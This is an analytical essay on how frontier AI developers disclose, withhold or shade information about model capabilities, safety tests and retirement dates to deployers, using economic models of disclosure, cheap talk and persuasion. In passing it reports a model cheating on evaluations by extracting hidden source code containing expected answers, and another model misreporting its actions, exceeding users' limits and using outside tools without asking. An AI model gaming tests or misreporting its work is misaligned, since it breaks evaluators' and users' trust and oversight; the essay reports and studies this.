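If a developer reported in the public summary that its internal model was far better than its public one at using other software, a clinic company could guess that a similar product was coming. But the developer might have no plan to sell the model, and Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could struggle to verify a report. They also warn that other developers could speed up if they learned that a rival was shifting computing power to internal research.

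None of these proposals gives deployers the detailed information. This makes sense for the dangers they mainly address, since a clinic company doesn't need to know how close a model is to helping with a biological weapon. A forecast of how well a model will book appointments poses much less risk to the public, and the main obstacle to sharing it is its commercial value to competitors. Deployers would have to negotiate for such forecasts themselves or rely on what the developer publishes.

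### How well forecasts hold up

Scoring a forecast requires measuring the finished model, and even this can be difficult. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, two weeks before the model's general release to software developers. The estimates differ only in how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

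| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A forecast by OpenAI of a 24-hour time horizon would have been too high by METR's first estimate and too low by the other two. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions. A deployer would do better to ask for forecasts about its own tasks, where it can decide in advance what counts as success.

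Capability trends do sometimes hold. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and found an incremental improvement in line with earlier models. Its best estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That estimate may be precise enough for a deployer to conclude that no great jump has occurred, but too imprecise to show whether the model can finish a particular three-hour job.

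Other forecasts failed within months. Researchers using data up to April 2026 made a median prediction that the time horizon for tasks models complete without writing out their reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers estimated that Astra, which OpenAI released that September, probably already had a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly reached the limit of their tests, but even the low end of the range is twice what they had expected by 2028. They were outsiders working from past models and had none of the evidence OpenAI would have gathered while training Astra, so their error is weak evidence of how well OpenAI itself could forecast.

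A developer can also predict a model's abilities correctly and still be wrong about its release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model had not accurately reported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and that it sometimes used outside tools without asking. A deployer needs to estimate separately how likely a model is to be able to do a task and how likely the developer is to release it.

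The consequences of a delay depend on its length. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so a clinic company that had cancelled its referral feature in expectation of an October model would have waited only a few weeks longer for a successor. If the delay had lasted a year, cancelling the feature could have been an expensive mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it does not establish whether the new model can do everything the shelved one could. But it does show a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra. On a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher and cost less than a third as much per task.

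### Notice that a model will be withdrawn

Retirement dates should be easier for a developer to predict, because it sets them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews may get only two weeks. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Customers get an email, and their software can look up a model's shutdown date automatically.

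The table combines OpenAI's notices, as they stood in November 2026, with release dates from endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software and models lose support.

| Model | Release | Notice | Shutdown | Length of notice | Time from release to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 3 months | 32 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
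| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 2025 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 6 months | 17 months |
| GPT-Image-2 | Apr 2026 | Nov 10, 2026 | Feb 10, 2027 | 3 months | 10 months |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be generally available models, yet their users got three months' notice instead of six, and OpenAI does not explain why on its notice page. The newer models in the table were available for less time, but this pattern arises partly because the table can include a recent model only if OpenAI is retiring it early. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was still active in late November.

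Shutdown dates can also change. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an email that gave July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for one text-to-speech model. By November, OpenAI's page listed the date as January 6, 2027, so customers who had rushed to replace the model had more time than they thought. The post also includes a correction that another model in the announcement was not being retired.

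OpenAI's recommended replacements have been less stable than its retirement dates. In June, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-Image-2 to customers who were losing an older image model on December 1. Five months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-Image-2 too, so a deployer that followed the advice will have to move twice in under a year. OpenAI also first recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, according to a table copied in another forum post, *Clarification needed*. It later recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released more than three months after announcing GPT-5's retirement. A company that began testing GPT-5.5 immediately could still use it, but would end up on an older model than a company that waited.

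Deployers that have fine-tuned a model have more to lose when the base model is retired, because their version stops working too. They may also be unable to fine-tune a replacement on the same platform. OpenAI began closing its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Before paying for fine-tuning, deployers need to know how long the base model will be available and whether they will be able to fine-tune a successor.

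Notice periods do not cover every way of losing a model. Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after launch, and its users would have had no warning under any retirement policy. A deployer that cannot tolerate an interruption needs a second model ready, even if the developer's published dates have been reliable.

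## When claims can be checked: why developers disclose or stay silent

A developer that has tested a model can give deployers all of the results, some of them or none. Two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, argue that a seller in this position will disclose everything, even if no law requires it, provided that the information is verifiable. Information is verifiable if the recipient or a third party can check whether it is true. In practice, developers disclose much less than the argument predicts, and its assumptions help explain why.

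### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman imagines a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot get away with lying, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. The seller can still be vague, but if it claims only that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. If it makes no claim, they should assume the box is empty.

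The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it for free, and a deployer pays a price equal to the quality it expects. If every developer stayed silent, the deployer would pay the average, 50. Developers with models above 50 would earn more by proving their quality. Only models between 0 and 50 would then remain in the silent group, so the deployer would pay 25 for one. Developers with models between 25 and 50 would then disclose too, and the price would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards zero. Economists call this unravelling. It continues because the best model in any silent group is better than the group's average.

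Most developers charge list prices that do not depend on what a customer thinks of the model. Milgrom's version fits this better. Its price is fixed, buyers purchase more when they expect higher quality, and the seller still discloses everything.

In the reliability example, a developer with a reliable model earns the fee of 30 if it proves the model is reliable and nothing if it stays silent, so it provides the proof. The deployer takes silence to mean that the model is unreliable and declines. Expected welfare is 52, the same as if the deployer already knew whether the model was reliable.

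### The cost of proof

Proving a claim usually requires resources, such as engineers' time or an outside evaluator's fee. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out the standard model of costly disclosure, which goes back to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s.

Suppose disclosure costs 10, and let T be the quality at which a developer does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosure earns it T − 10. Silence earns it the average quality of the silent developers, who are spread evenly between 0 and T, so their average is T/2. Therefore

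T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20.

Developers with a quality below 20 stay silent and receive 10. A developer with a quality of 18 would have only 8 left after paying 10 for proof. The quality threshold for disclosure is always twice the cost of proof, and once that cost reaches 50, no developer discloses.

Developers as a group lose from this arrangement. They receive 50 on average whether or not they disclose, but 80% of them now spend 10 on proof. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit to never disclosing. That conclusion depends on information affecting only the price, but in the reliability example it also prevents a bad deployment. If proof cost 10 there, a developer with a reliable model would still pay for it, and expected welfare would fall only from 52 to 48. If proof cost more than 30, the developer would stay silent unless the deployer helped to pay. Deploying a reliable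 model adds 130 to welfare, so any cost between 30 and 130 could block a disclosure that was worthwhile overall.

### Doubt about whether a test took place

Silence is harder to interpret if the developer may never have run the test. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the managers have any information, and managers who have none cannot prove it.

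Suppose deployers think there is a 50% chance that a developer did not run a test, and disclosure is free. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no results, and their models have an average quality of 50. Another T/2 developers have tested their models, found a quality below T and kept quiet, and their average is T/2. The average quality of all the silent developers is therefore

(50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2).

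At the threshold, this must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Developers with worse results stay silent, and deployers pay them 41.4 because they can't tell them apart from developers that have not tested. Developers that have not tested are underpaid, since they also receive 41.4 but their models have an average quality of 50.

Even a small doubt can hide many bad results. The table shows the quality below which developers with test results stay silent.

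| Chance that no test was run | Threshold if disclosure is free | Threshold if disclosure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 |
| 1% | 9 | 23 |
| 10% | 24 | 35 |
| 50% | 41 | 52 |

In the reliability example, the same 50% doubt instead harms the companies by keeping reliable but untested models out of use. A silent developer's model has only a 0.25 probability of being reliable, so the deployer declines it. The deployer also avoids unreliable models this way, but expected welfare still falls from 52 to 26.

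Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's product tests occasionally fail to give a clear answer. A seller that knows its product is poor can therefore stay silent, and buyers will think its tests may have been inconclusive. Inconclusive tests are a realistic possibility for frontier models, given that METR did not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

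Bad news from outside a company can lead it to disclose more. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) suggests that when investors learn of a problem independently, managers may release information showing that it is less serious than investors feared. If a researcher published a new attack on AI models, developers whose models resisted it would have a reason to release their results. Deployers could then be more suspicious of developers that stayed silent.

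### Buyers who accept silence

Unravelling also requires buyers to be sceptical, and many are not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good results and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when the sender stayed silent, unless they got repeated feedback. A deployer may choose a model only a few times a year and never find out what the developer left out, so it has little chance to learn.

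Suppose half of deployers assume that a silent developer's model is average and pay 50 for it. The rest correctly infer that its quality is below the disclosure threshold, T, and pay T/2. Silence then earns a developer 25 + T/4 on average. A developer at the threshold earns the same by disclosing or staying silent, so T = 25 + T/4, which gives a threshold of about 33. The deployers who assume silent developers' models are average therefore pay 50 for models with an average quality of about 17.

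Silence also looks less suspicious when most companies are silent. *Unmitigated?* (2026) finds that most of the world's largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, so outsiders cannot distinguish a company that quietly manages its risks well from one that does nothing. Companies that do disclose get little credit and may attract criticism. Most of the companies studied are not frontier developers, but frontier developers may face similar incentives. Five developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a low score but have little reason to stand out.

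Buyers also need to be sceptical about partial disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of a seller's results. The seller shows its best ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst result shown. A deployer that sees five scores in a launch announcement should assume the same about any other tests, but it may not know how many the developer ran. Milgrom's basic model avoids this problem by assuming that a buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know".

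Some deployers do not know which results to request. Grossman argues that buyers can ask a seller directly about a few specific facts, but accepts that a legal duty to disclose may help when a product, such as a house, has so many possible defects that buyers don't know what to ask about first. An AI model is like a house in this respect.

### Results that help rivals or claimants

The effect of disclosure on competitors depends on the kind of news. Smith distinguishes good news about one firm from good news about a whole market. A developer that proves it has a large technical lead may discourage competitors as well as impress customers, so it has both reasons to disclose. Evidence that clinics will pay well for booking agents would also impress customers, but a developer may keep that evidence private because it would attract competitors. In a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, which Smith describes,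 a firm may disclose only moderate results, because very good news would prompt another party to take action that harms the firm.

Risk findings can help competitors too, if they reveal how a developer fixed a problem. They can also help people who sue the developer, and this legal risk is likely to be greatest for the worst findings. Developers with the worst results also gain the least from disclosure. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, once the price buyers pay silent developers falls below 5, a developer at 5 gains by revealing its quality, but never by more than 5, so a small legal risk is enough to keep it quiet.

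### Which claims about a frontier model can be checked

Some claims are too vague to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot verify this because it is unclear what "best" means. A developer's claim that a model is its safest yet has the same problem unless the developer specifies the tests and the results.

Customers can repeat a public test on a released model if they have the code and prompts. Mathematical claims can be easier to check. If Anthropic publishes its model's formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, anyone with the right software can check it, but they cannot confirm from the proof that the model produced it in 30 hours.

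Customers cannot check claims about unreleased models, or about models without their safeguards, because they lack the necessary access. To check OpenAI's internal simulation of GPT-6 Astra, an outsider would need the tasks, the model's responses and the monitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that verifying frontier models' safety is largely left to developers or evaluators they hire.

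Verifying that a developer has left nothing out is even harder. A failed test, or a near miss in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed, may leave no trace outside the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expresses doubt that insurers or voluntary reporting schemes could get developers to share near misses that might damage their reputation.

### Control over what there is to find

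The models of disclosure above treat a developer's knowledge as given. In reality, a developer decides which tests to run and can avoid learning something it would rather not report. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, therefore look beyond the decision to disclose. They identify four ways in which a company can manage information about risk:

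- **Generation:** influencing what research takes place and how.
- **Visibility:** controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the company.
- **Perceived credibility:** shaping how people interpret evidence and whether they trust it.
- **Acknowledgment:** avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

A developer could, for example, skip a test of medical advice, restrict the results to one team, dismiss an outside study as unrealistic, or describe a recurring failure as a quality issue. Only restricting the results is the kind of silence that Grossman and Milgrom studied. Skipping the test creates the doubt in Dye's model about whether a test took place, except that here the developer controls how likely it is that none did.

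Ezell and Bucknall draw these categories from the histories of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Tobacco companies funded research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, drug companies did not publish unfavourable trials, and chemical companies withheld evidence of toxicity. There is much less evidence about AI companies. In their abstract, Ezell and Bucknall state that AI developers often control how risk information is produced and shared, and that they "may have incentives" to conceal or distort it, but they describe no case in which a developer did so. The histories are a good reason to look for these practices at AI companies, but they cannot show how common the practices are there.

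*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that developers have an incentive to suppress records of dangers unless they are required to document those dangers and outsiders scrutinize the documents. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of remedies include moving risk assessments outside the company and requiring certain experiments, which affect what evidence is produced. They also include limiting confidentiality and protecting whistleblowers, which help that evidence reach people outside the company.

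### What independent testing changes

An independent evaluator can make a claim checkable without making all the evidence public. For instance, it can examine a model's responses to dangerous requests and publish how often the safeguards failed, but not the requests. This reduces the risk of helping competitors or attackers. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), letting outside experts verify safety claims would also encourage less cautious developers to invest more in safety. There is some evidence that publicity has this effect. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites an independent audit that exposed gaps in AI systems' error rates, which the providers then narrowed.

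Regular independent testing also makes silence easier to interpret. If deployers know that an evaluator offers the same test to every developer and that 90% accept, the chance that a particular model went untested is 10%. This lowers the threshold in the table above from 41 to 24 when disclosure is free. If the evaluator publishes every result, developers cannot withhold a bad one and let deployers think the model might not have been tested, although they can still refuse the test.

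What deployers learn depends heavily on who controls publication. METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas a developer reporting its own results could have chosen the most favorable one. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish. If a developer can veto a report, deployers cannot tell whether a missing report means that the model did badly or that it was not evaluated.

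Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave a buyer worse off, because the seller may respond by disclosing less. Suppose a developer would have paid 10 to prove that its model's quality is 30. If it expects an evaluator's rough test to bring deployers' estimates close to 30 anyway, it may save the money, leaving deployers with a rough estimate instead of proof. When the seller must instead pay to conceal information, Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information can encourage it to reveal more. This is a reason to make it expensive for a developer to withhold a result from its evaluator.

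## When claims cannot be checked: cheap talk and commitment

A developer can tell a deployer many things that the deployer cannot check. For example, a developer's salesperson might tell a clinic company on a call that the next model will handle referral letters well, and the company can only decide whether to believe it. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be checked.

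In the reliability example, cheap talk achieves nothing. Suppose the deployer believed the developer whenever it described its model as reliable. The developer would then make that claim whether or not it was true, because it would earn the fee of 30 either way. Since the deployer would hear the same claim in both cases, the probability that the model is reliable would stay at 0.4, and going ahead would still have an expected result of −20. The deployer therefore declines, and everyone gets 0.

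This happens even if the developer is honest, because the deployer cannot tell an honest developer from a dishonest one. The developer's word would be just as useless to a more optimistic deployer. If the deployer put the probability of reliability at 0.6, it would go ahead whatever the developer said.

### Forecasts from a biased developer

The developer in the reliability example wants the same decision whatever the truth is, but in other cases a developer's interests depend partly on the truth. It might want a customer to rely on its next model slightly more than is wise, but not so much that the product fails in public. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can then convey some information, but only vaguely. The speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth is in.

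Suppose the developer knows x, the share of referral letters its next model will process without help from staff. The clinic company knows only that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It chooses y, the share of letters it plans for the model to process, and does best when y = x. The developer earns money from usage, so it prefers y = x + b, where b measures its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and its own ideal.

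The developer's precise claims would not be honest. If b is 0.1 and the company believed every claim, a developer with x = 0.5 would claim 0.6. If the company subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the developer would claim 0.7.

Now suppose the developer says only "low" when x is below some cut-off, a, and "high" when it is above. A company that hears "low" plans for the middle of the lower range, a/2. A company that hears "high" plans for the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must find the two plans equally good, or developers just to one side of it would want to switch messages. Its ideal plan, a + b, must therefore be halfway between them:

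a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the company plans for either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with x = 0.3 would like a plan of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A developer with a slightly weaker model prefers the lower plan, so it has no reason to lie. As b rises, the cut-off falls, reaching 0 at b = 0.25. From that point on, every developer would say "high" and the company would learn nothing.

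A third message would not be credible with b = 0.1. The same condition applies at every cut-off, so each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the three widths would add up to about 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 available. Three messages become possible when b is below 1/12. With b = 0.05, for example, the cut-offs are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

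Because the ranges widen, bad news is more precise than good news. With b = 0.1, "low" covers a range 0.3 wide, while "high" covers one 0.7 wide. A deployer can learn more from a developer's admission that its next model will struggle with a task than from a claim that it will do well.

The developer also loses from this vagueness. The company's average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, with no information, and about 0.031 with the two messages. The developer's average loss is always higher than the company's by b², because a company that understands the bias does not overestimate x on average. With b = 0.1, the developer loses about 0.041 on average, but would lose only 0.01 if the company knew the truth. It would therefore be better off if it could force itself to be honest.

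Crawford and Sobel's result is about what cheap talk can achieve, and it can always achieve less. If the clinic company ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the company is then right to ignore them. (Their proof that these vague equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected without changing the theorem.)

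In practice, a deployer does not know b, but it can look at how the developer earns money. A developer that receives a share of the deployer's revenue may have less reason to exaggerate than one that charges per token.

### Commitment to a reporting rule

A commitment is a rule for what a developer will report, which it fixes before it knows the facts and cannot change afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes which rule a sender would choose if it could commit to any rule. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report the full result of the investigation, but can decide which witnesses and forensic tests to use. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every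 guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The developer in the reliability example can do the same thing. Suppose it commits to endorsing every reliable model and a share, q, of unreliable ones. Endorsed reliable models then make up 0.4 of all models, and endorsed unreliable models make up 0.6q. The deployer gains 100 from each reliable model and loses 100 from each unreliable one, so it will follow the endorsement as long as 0.6q is no more than 0.4, which means q can be at most two-thirds.

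With q at two-thirds, the developer endorses 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8 of all models. Half of the endorsed models are reliable, so the deployer is just willing to go ahead. The expected results are:

- **Developer:** 0.8 × 30 = 24
- **Deployer:** 0.4 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 0
- **Outsiders:** −0.4 × 80 = −32
- **Welfare:** 24 + 0 − 32 = −8

The developer earns twice as much as it would if the deployer knew the truth. Welfare is lower than it would be if the deployer knew the truth (52) or if the developer stayed silent (0). The next table shows how the results change with the share of unreliable models that the developer endorses.

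| Unreliable models endorsed | Probability that an endorsed model is reliable | Developer | Deployer | Outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 40 | 0 | 52 |
| One-third | 0.67 | 18 | 20 | −16 | 22 |
| Half | 0.57 | 21 | 10 | −24 | 7 |
| Two-thirds | 0.50 | 24 | 0 | −32 | −8 |
| All (deployer declines) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Welfare becomes negative once the developer endorses more than about 58% of unreliable models, although the deployer still expects a small gain at that point.

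A developer could choose a test that every reliable model passes and one-third of unreliable models fail, instead of tossing a coin to decide which unreliable models to endorse. It would not need to promise to publish the result, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same if the sender can withhold results, provided the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports. So a developer can benefit from choosing a weak test even when withholding the result looks like bad news.

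In Crawford and Sobel's model, closer interests make more information credible, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that with commitment, closer interests can reduce the information conveyed. If the deployer lost only 80 from an unreliable model, it would be more willing to deploy, as the developer wants. But the developer could then endorse up to five-sixths of unreliable models and the deployer would still follow its endorsements.

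Commitment does not always lead to a misleading rule, either. In the referral example, where the clinic company chooses how far to rely on the model, the developer's best rule is to reveal x exactly. In the reliability example, the developer benefits from vagueness because the deployer faces a yes-or-no decision. The developer can give some unreliable models the same report as reliable ones, stopping just before the deployer would refuse.

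Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, found that simple learning programs can discover these rules by trial and error. In their simulation, a "professor" recommends students to a "recruiter". One-third of the students are strong, and the professor gains whenever the recruiter hires a student, strong or weak. In theory, the professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones. Over 200,000 interactions, the professor program often settled on recommending every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. It also often reversed the meaning of the messages, so the recruiter learned to hire the students it did not recommend. On average, the professor earned 0.54 per student, compared with a theoretical maximum of 0.67, and the recruiter earned 0.06. Unlike most deployers,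 the recruiter program could always see which rule the other side was using.

### Are published testing policies commitments?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several situations in which commitment is realistic. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A software company can let customers use a limited trial version, so they see both the test and the result. A developer could similarly register its test plan with an outside evaluator before testing starts, or let deployers try the model on their own tasks.

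Frontier developers also publish policies on how they test models and respond to the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company evaluates catastrophic risks and decides whether and how to develop and deploy models. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

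The effect of a revision depends on when it happens and whether deployers can see it. If a developer could secretly change its rule after seeing the results, it would do so whenever a model failed, and its endorsement would be cheap talk. An announced change that takes effect before testing begins does much less damage, because deployers can judge the next model by the new rule. A deployer should therefore check whether the rule changed between the start of testing and the publication of the results.

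Anthropic makes this easier by publishing a dated log of changes with its reasons. The policy has changed less than the number of versions suggests. In the log, Anthropic (2026) describes the changes in version 3.1, released five weeks after version 3.0, as minor clarifications of wording that readers had asked about. Version 3.0 was a larger revision. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing it that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it was adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

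A log records changes to the rule, but not whether the company followed it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports introduced in the new version of the policy but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The new version also sets out how Anthropic selects external reviewers, when they get access and what they examine. These provisions bring the policy closer to a real commitment because an outsider can notice when Anthropic departs from its rule, although Anthropic can still revise the provisions.

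GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it will not honor. The economics of commitment supports this view, because deployers learn nothing from a promise they expect the developer to break but something from a weaker one that it will keep. GovAI is also concerned that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

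Because Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophic risks, the clinic company would need a similar commitment about ordinary failures, such as a promise to test every new version on an agreed set of medical questions and send the company the results, good or bad.

### Repeated dealing and reputation

Claims are no longer cheap talk when lying carries a penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) covers this case, which falls between cheap talk and the verifiable disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom studied. In the reliability example, a developer with an unreliable model gains 30 if the deployer believes its lie, so any penalty above 30 would make it tell the truth.

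Future business can provide that penalty. Suppose the developer keeps offering the deployer new models, each with a 0.4 probability of being reliable, and the deployer will never believe it again after one lie. An honest developer earns 12 per model on average. A developer that lies about an unreliable model earns 30 immediately but loses all later income, so honesty pays if it expects to offer at least 30/12 = 2.5 more models. If the relationship has the same chance of continuing after each model, that chance must be at least 5/7, or about 71%.

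The deployer also has to discover the lie, which can be difficult without the developer's logs. If the deployer discovers only half of the developer's lies, honesty is better for the developer than lying only if it expects at least five more models and the chance that the relationship continues is at least 83%. A developer that expects the deployer to switch to a competitor soon, or that badly needs revenue this year, may decide to lie.

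Reputation deters lying more strongly when deployers talk to one another. If the developer has ten similar customers and lies privately to one, it still gains only 30, but it risks losing 120 per future model if the others find out. This deterrent is weaker for a public statement such as a system card. A false claim there could persuade all ten customers at once, so the developer would gain 300 and would again need to expect 2.5 more models for honesty to be worthwhile.

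Reputation deters a developer from lying only if deployers are also able to leave. If the clinic company has built its product around one model and would need a year to replace it, the developer can expect to keep most of its income after a lie. Reputation with deployers protects outsiders only from failures that deployers notice and care about.

### Rival developers

A deployer can also ask several developers. Each has a reason to point out its rivals' weaknesses, which helps when the deployer can check the claims. An uncheckable warning about a rival's model is still cheap talk, because the developer would give the same warning even if the model were good.

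*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions in which competition solves the problem even though no single provider shares the user's interests. In one example, a doctor consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant drug companies sponsor a model, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' interests matches the doctor's. Collina and colleagues prove that when some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's, competition can give the user almost as good a result as a provider that fully shared those interests. In one version of the result, the user tries each provider and then picks only one, much as a deployer usually does.

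Each provider in this model commits to a way of answering before the user chooses, so its answers are not cheap talk. Collina and colleagues compare this commitment to fixing an AI model's weights and releasing it. The assumption is reasonable for an AI model that answers questions, but a developer's sales staff can change their answers from one customer to the next.

The biases also have to differ. In the reliability example, every developer earns 30 when a deployer uses its model, whether or not the model works. No combination of these interests includes the deployer's concern for reliability, so adding more such developers does not satisfy the condition. Similarly, developers that all charge by the token may agree that a customer should use AI for a task, even when the best choice is to use none of their models.

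Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of providers' interests can come close to a user's when no single provider's interests do. In one test, they wrote a prompt to represent a person's ethical judgements and produced up to 100 reworded versions to represent imperfectly aligned AI models. They then used each prompt to judge 1,000 scenarios. The best mix of the reworded versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found similar results with film ratings and opinion polls. These tests make the assumption more plausible for errors that vary from model to model, but provide little evidence about commercial biases that developers share.

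### Trust in the laboratory

People often tell the truth even when theory predicts that they will not. *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) studies a supplier that must decide how much production capacity to build before it knows how much a manufacturer will order. The manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and reports it to the supplier, truthfully or not. The manufacturer wants plenty of capacity and does not pay for it, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Standard theory predicts that the report will be unrelated to the real forecast and that the supplier will ignore it.

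In the experiment's hardest version, the supplier paid 60 for each unit of capacity and received 75 for each unit it sold, so it lost four times as much on an unsold unit as it earned on a sold one. The manufacturer resold each unit for 100. Its forecast was between 100 and 400 units, and final demand could be up to 75 units higher or lower. Players switched to a random, anonymous partner every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Yet the manufacturer reported 0.65 more units on average for each extra unit in its forecast, and the supplier built 0.63 more units of capacity for each extra unit reported. Reports were also informative in the other three versions.

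The hardest version had only eight participants, although they played 100 rounds. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, repeated that version for 30 rounds with 44 participants at the University of Michigan and 46 at Cornell, and the result held in both groups. At Cornell, a forecast 100 units higher led to a report about 72 units higher, which in turn led to about 44 more units of capacity.

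Participants still exaggerated. On average, a manufacturer at Cornell with a forecast of 150 would report about 216, and one with a forecast of 250 would report about 287. Suppliers discounted these reports but did not ignore them. After a report of 287, they built about 222 units on average, whereas a supplier that ignored reports would maximise its expected profit by always building about 159. Manufacturers exaggerated most when the forecast was poor, which is when a supplier most needs accurate information.

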